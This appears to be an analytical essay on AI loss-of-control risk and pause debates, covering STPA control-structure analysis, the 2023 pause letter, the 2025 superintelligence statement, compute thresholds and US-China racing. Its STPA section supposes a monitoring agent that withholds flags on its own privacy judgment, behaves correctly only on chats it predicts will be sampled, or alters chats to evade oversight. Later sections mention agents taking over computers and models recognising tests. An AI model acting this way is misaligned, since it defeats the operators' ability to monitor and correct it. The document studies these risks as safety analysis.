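Reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant whose search tool retrieves a real but outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though the search tool, the model and the technician each did their usual job. In *Viewpoint*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy apply the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that complex systems whose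 parts depend closely on each other will almost inevitably have major accidents if they run for long enough. Bianchi and colleagues expect AI systems to become like this as more of them interact.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method for such accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a company or a machine, keeps a process within safe bounds by observing it and acting on it. An accident means that this control was inadequate, even if no part broke. Engineers use a technique called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for inadequate control in advance.

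In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) analyze a hypothetical case in four steps. In this case, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag any sign of a planned bombing.

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place. The hazard, meaning the state of the system that could lead to the loss, is a bomb threat that nobody has identified.
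2. **Draw the control structure.** Human operators control the monitoring system. They learn how it is doing by reading samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and by comparing its flags with threats they hear about from other sources. They can change its instructions, add or remove search terms, or shut it down.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The operators might fail to withdraw a faulty agent, change a good one unnecessarily, act too late, or put the agent back into service too soon.
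4. **Explain how each could happen.** The operators might depend on the agent so heavily that they tolerate its errors. They might miscalculate its error rate. An update might take weeks to approve while the plotters switch to new code words.

Drawing the structure shows weaknesses that testing the agent alone would miss. Suppose there is one missed threat among a million unflagged chats. If the operators read 1,000 of them at random, they have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Month after month, the samples would probably contain no missed threats, so the operators would have to rely almost entirely on their other sources to discover that the agent was missing threats.

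The last step also includes misalignment. In one scenario, the agent has learned in training to value privacy, so it doesn't flag some chats that would identify people. In another, the agent can predict which chats the operators will sample and follows its instructions only for those. A single STPA diagram can therefore include a tired operator, a slow approval process and a deceptive agent. Few other engineering tools already cover both groups' concerns.

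*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses STPA and two related methods to examine a coding agent inside a typical AI company. One danger it identifies is that a shutdown command arrives after the agent has done harm, because the warning sat in a queue or the company took too long to approve the command. The paper came out in June 2026, the same month OpenAI let its tests continue despite an alert about its agents.

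Carlucci and colleagues also found that the safety policies AI companies publish name someone who can extend the use of a model before an audit is complete, but nobody who can cut it back. The researchers also describe how safeguards can weaken without any single bad decision. Exceptions accumulate, reviewers face more code than they can read, and a company replaces the model but keeps monitors it adjusted for the old one. More reliable agents could make this worse, since people tend to relax controls that rarely catch anything.

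### When the system works against its controllers

STPA can identify deception as a possible cause of an accident, but it can't show whether a particular agent is deceptive or how likely it is to deceive. Barrett and colleagues leave alignment itself out of scope and consider it an open question whether STPA would work for AGI. Carlucci and colleagues decided against estimating probabilities because no catastrophic loss of control has ever occurred and tests of what models are inclined to do are still too crude. They also deliberately don't rank the dangers they found, so a company would have to decide which to address first.

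A hostile system also undermines the feedback that the method depends on. In the chat-monitoring example, the agency could choose its samples at random on a computer that the agent can't reach. The agent might then alter the chats, so the agency would need to keep the originals somewhere else. Each remedy prevents one kind of tampering, but a more capable agent may find others. One of the related methods that Carlucci and colleagues used explicitly assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and it no longer applies if an agent changes its behaviour to evade monitoring.

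Barrett and colleagues find hope in large organisations, where a chief executive controls thousands of employees who together know far more than any one person. Engineers have used STPA on such organisations. But employees have different interests, and some will report a colleague who breaks the rules. Thousands of copies of one model may share the same goal, and they work much faster than the people who supervise them. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that speed and the scale of possible deception could make controlling a superintelligence a different problem. They think STPA would still be useful in that case, because designers who couldn't draw a workable control structure would learn that they shouldn't build the system.

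## Should frontier AI development be paused or limited?

Gary Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky both want companies to stop building more powerful AI, though Marcus thinks humanity would survive a machine uprising and Yudkowsky doesn't. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who fears losing control of AI, opposes a pause. So do Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. People's views on a pause therefore depend less on which kind of failure they fear than on how fast they expect AI to improve and whom they would trust to enforce a limit.

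### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the end of that month, and over 30,000 people eventually signed.

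Bengio and Russell signed the letter, and *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) includes Marcus at number 26. Russell argued in the *Observer* that nobody really knew how GPT-4 worked, so nobody could rule out that it had goals of its own. Bengio was more concerned that machines could now pass for people in conversation, and that companies were speeding up at the expense of caution. Marcus told Reuters that the letter wasn't perfect but its spirit was right. He complained that companies were becoming secretive, which made it harder for society to defend itself.

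Narayanan and Kapoor criticized the letter that same month. They thought it focused on speculative dangers, such as campaigns of deliberate disinformation, and overlooked present ones, such as people relying on tools that get things wrong. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* that he had refused to sign because the letter understated the danger, and he called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown.

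No leading laboratory paused. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Slowing down to work on their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument has merit, but a company could use it at every stage, because the next model will always be more informative than the last.

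The letter may also have hurt its own cause. Mowshowitz declined to sign it but was at first glad that it existed. He later called that a mistake in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, writing that opponents had used the letter for years to mock anyone who worried about future AI, including people who had never wanted a pause.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

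The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

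Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed a statement calling for a prohibition. Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Kokotajlo signed because he thought it was basically common sense. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, supported the statement, although he would have written a different one.

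Hardin's announcement doesn't list Marcus, Narayanan or Kapoor among the prominent signatories, but that doesn't prove they declined to sign. Marcus could sign without contradicting himself, since he opposes a permanent ban on superintelligence but not a conditional one. Narayanan and Kapoor would find it harder to sign, because they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and regulators can't easily ban something that nobody can define.

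Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made the most serious objection to the statement. A ban would need worldwide enforcement, and he feared this would mean a global body with essentially unchecked power. He also didn't see how existing research could continue if researchers had to prove superintelligence safe before building it. One critic of Ball replied that countries already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that campaigners had called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark explains that the statement leaves its terms loose on purpose, and that lawyers can work out the details once there is the political will for a ban.

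Tegmark's comparison supports making the demand before writing the law, but it doesn't answer Ball's point about enforcement. An inspector can see a child in a factory, but a company may not know it is training a superintelligence until it has finished.

In 2025, Mowshowitz reassured sceptics that if superintelligence was years away, a ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime. That reassurance no longer applies for people who share Kokotajlo's current forecast of superintelligence in 2027.

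### What each side wants to stop

By the end of 2026, the main positions differed on nearly every practical question.

| | What would stop | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | All work towards superintelligence | Governments, through a treaty backed by force | No fixed date |
| Marcus | Building, or at least deploying, AI that nobody can trust | Customers, since he doubts that governments will act | Reliable and trustworthy systems |
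| Amodei | Nothing, but models would improve more slowly | Outside evaluators, then governments | No fixed date; companies would take as long as each model needs |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Only particular dangerous uses | Existing regulators and institutions | Evidence that the use is safe |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, can't choose which goals the systems end up with, and would get no second chance with one that was much more capable than people. They would therefore forbid anyone to run more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient or powerful.

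In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Marcus found its account of how everyone dies unconvincing. They reply that a person can be sure of losing to the best chess program without being able to predict its moves. The comparison helps show who would win, but Marcus doubts that losing would mean everyone's death. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would use the planet's resources for its own ends, and that people would die as a side effect. Their answer depends on the superintelligence becoming powerful enough to do this before anyone can fight back, which Marcus doesn't accept.

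Marcus called for a boycott of generative AI on 9 September 2026. He wants companies to stop building what he calls incorrigible AI, meaning AI that nobody can trust or align, and to stop giving it access to the internet. He would lift the ban if developers either made language models more reliable or started again with determinism as the main goal. He was optimistic when he testified to the Senate in 2023, but has since lost faith in the government, so he sees a boycott as a last resort.

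A boycott reduces a company's income but can't stop it from using its own models, and the 2026 incidents happened inside companies and a government institute before any customer was involved. Marcus also doesn't specify how reliable a system must be. The Princeton measures could supply a standard, but meeting it would end the pause only for people who agree with him that unreliability is the problem. Yudkowsky would still want to know what an agent was trying to do, even if it almost never made a mistake.

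Amodei's plan has three steps. Anthropic has already committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees so they can check whether the company keeps its promises. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. The third is an agreement with authoritarian countries, to the extent that it can be verified. His immediate worry is that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over computers across the internet.

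In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with his company's earlier position. In June, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can want the ability to pause without wanting to use it now, but there is little point in developing that ability if stopping is infeasible.

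Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky would object that pacing only postpones the problem, because if nobody has learned to align a superintelligence in the year or two Amodei hopes to gain, the companies will build it anyway. Amodei answers that today's models are extremely informative about what goes wrong in AI, so a year of research on them could reduce the danger a great deal. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise would be more useful to outsiders if he had said what would change his mind.

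### Do warnings of extinction help the companies?

Marcus accuses people who warn of extinction, whom he calls "Doomers", of making the problem worse. He thinks the net effect of ten years of these warnings has been to make the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors who hear that the technology is powerful enough to kill everyone put in billions more. He adds that none of the safety research the "Doomers" have funded has produced a working solution to the core problem.

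Some history supports his view. Fear of dangerous AI was one reason for founding both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei concedes that his strategy of setting a good example works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

But Marcus gives no evidence that the warnings, rather than growing sales and abilities, attracted the money. Kokotajlo remembers OpenAI colleagues who thought they had to sell the public on AGI, or people would get angry and not let the company build it. They evidently didn't expect fear to be good for business. Marcus also lists "the Pause letter" among the Doomers' publicity successes, though he signed it himself. And a pause would cost the companies money, whatever effect the warnings have had so far.

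The charge has more force against the companies' own proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs. Its main example is his proposal to let the government block models that fail safety tests, which it predicts would burden freely available models most.

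Amodei replied to this kind of criticism in August, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, itself included (Fortune, 2026). He also thinks that some regulations restrain powerful companies while others protect them. Laws can spare small companies, for example by applying only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions free them from the burden.

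Amodei's motives matter less if someone else decides how fast Anthropic moves. An evaluator invited by Anthropic can report that the company is moving too fast but can't make it stop, whereas a regulator with legal powers could. Karpf's objection is therefore a reason to prefer binding rules to voluntary ones, not a reason to oppose slowing down.

### Can society adapt instead?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, meaning better able to limit harm and recover from it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk and reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal. They warn that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence will make things much worse by deepening the inequality that such technologies tend to bring.

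Software security shows how the two approaches differ. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. One response is to keep such a model away from attackers, and the other is to find and repair the flaws first. Restricting access works only until an attacker builds a similar model, but a repair still protects everyone after that.

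But repairs take time. For this reason, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against new abilities. Resilience and pacing can therefore support each other, and the argument is mostly about how much time defenders need. If attackers can use a new ability after 3 months and defenders need 12 to prepare, society is exposed for 9 months each time a new ability appears.

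Misalignment researchers object that society may be unable to recover from the worst cases. To illustrate their reasoning, suppose society would lose 1 unit of benefits from a pause and suffer 100 units of harm from a catastrophe. A pause that was certain to prevent the catastrophe would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe was above 1%. If the pause had only a one in ten chance of working, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 10%.

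Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because nobody can measure the probability that goes into them. They also oppose licensing and other restrictions on who may build powerful AI, because everyone would then depend on a few systems and their owners. The usual reply is that governments that let development continue are also making a choice based on a guess about the odds. Continuing may not keep power dispersed either, since a handful of companies already lead the field.

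### How a compute threshold works

Most proposals to limit frontier development need a way to decide which models count. The usual one is a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. For a language model, the number is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

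Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, where the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks, but below the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. Yudkowsky and Soares's limit is far stricter than either. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need about 100 years to reach the EU's threshold.

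A regulator can apply this method before a model exists, because a developer has to plan its computing in advance. Large training runs also need thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Among models built at about the same time, compute is a fair guide to general ability.

A model's scale is a poor guide to its reliability. The Princeton researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Epic's faulty sepsis tool would fall far below any of these thresholds. The thresholds also apply regardless of what people use a model for, so they treat a model that recommends films the same as one that prescribes insulin. Reliability critics therefore have good reason to prefer rules about how models are used.

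In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a certain size, based on the American approach to aviation safety. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A model could pass all four tests and still make ordinary errors, such as booking a flight to London instead of Paris.

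Thresholds also go out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring in more developers, including smaller ones. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research on efficiency as well, and why Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions can last.

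A failed test could trigger a pause instead. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause some of its work, and other developers should pause related work until safeguards are in place. Reliability critics could add their own tests, such as a limit on how often an agent deletes data without permission. But any of these tests could be less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested.

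### Can AI research speed itself up?

A pause is more urgent if companies can reach strong AGI by continuing what they are doing now. Marcus doubts that they can. In *Not on the Best Path*, Hoffmann interviews him about his view that language models have reached a "point of diminishing returns". His doubt is consistent with his call for a pause, because he worries about people giving power to unreliable machines, which can happen without further progress. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 makes it hard to argue that the abilities of systems built on language models have stopped growing, even if their reliability has grown more slowly.

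Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong AGI to need slow practice in the real world, as self-driving cars did over two decades. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours. It concludes that self-driving cars took so long because they learned little from each hour of driving, and that better AI could learn more. The comparison overstates how quickly teenagers learn, because they start with years of experience of seeing and moving, but it does show that driving itself doesn't require two decades of practice.

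If the AI Futures Project is right about this, AI could also get better at AI research, and each improvement might help produce the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect research to be automated gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but points out that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast.

Some arithmetic shows how gradual change can still be very fast. Suppose AI's abilities double in the first T months, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, the total time for any number of doublings stays below

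T / (1 − r)

With T at 12 months and r at 0.8, the first five doublings take about 40 months instead of 60, and all later ones fit into the next 20. Infinitely many doublings are impossible, so something must eventually push r back to 1 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow experiments and a lack of real-world data to push it up early. The AI Futures Project expects r to rise only after AI has far surpassed people.

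The evidence from 2026 favours the faster view, though not decisively. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, but the resulting speedup may be modest. If writing code makes up 30% of research work, and AI does 80% of it instantly, research gets only about 1.3 times as fast. METR's estimate implies that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is stronger evidence because it covers research as a whole, but it is also very uncertain. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He is well placed to know this, but he is also trying to win support for a policy.

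On the other side, agents given two open-ended research projects in summer 2026 wrote papers that the original authors rejected. If choosing good questions remains a human job, the pace of research will increase for a while and then level off.

Narayanan told his audience in July that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He is probably right about jobs, since employers take time to change how they work. Slow adoption is less reassuring about loss of control, because agents can break into other companies' computers whether or not anyone has adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they neglected the risks before release, so the pace inside laboratories should matter more on their own view.

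People inside the laboratories have drawn a cautious conclusion from the same evidence. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). This is a much weaker demand than the one in 2023, but this time it came from the people who would have to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both of their companies endorsed the letter, according to TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

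### What if China doesn't stop?

Every proposal to slow AI development meets the objection that China will continue. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that they currently have far more computing power than China. Axios describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat.

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous it is. The table gives invented values for one country's result if nothing goes wrong.

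| | The other country slows | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 | 1 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would rather get 3 than 1. Now suppose that if one or both countries race, there is a 20% chance of a disaster worth −10 to each.

| | The other country slows | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow | 3 | −2 |
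| We race | 1.2 | −1.2 |

Slowing down is now the better choice if the other country also slows down, though racing is still better if the other country races. A country that believes in the danger therefore has no reason to cheat on an agreement, but it needs to know that the other side is keeping it. With these numbers, slowing down together becomes better than racing ahead alone once the chance of disaster exceeds about 7%. Leaders who think the chance is 1% will see a prisoner's dilemma, so persuading both governments that the danger is real may matter as much as the terms of a treaty.

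Marcus responds to the objection by arguing that it is time to make a deal with China. He also quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that if laboratories build something they consider dangerous because China will build it anyway, they should be "really, really, really sure" that it will. Amodei wants to seek cooperation while continuing to restrict exports of AI chips to China. One advantage of his approach is that a country in the lead can slow down a little on its own. If American companies are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months on extra safety work before anyone overtakes them. Yudkowsky and Soares need an agreement because the indefinite halt they propose would use up any lead.

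An agreement to pause or limit AI development would need ways to verify compliance. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends that the US government use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Inspectors could count large chip clusters much as they count missiles, but a limit on how fast AI improves itself is harder to verify because the work happens in data centres that a company may also use to serve customers.
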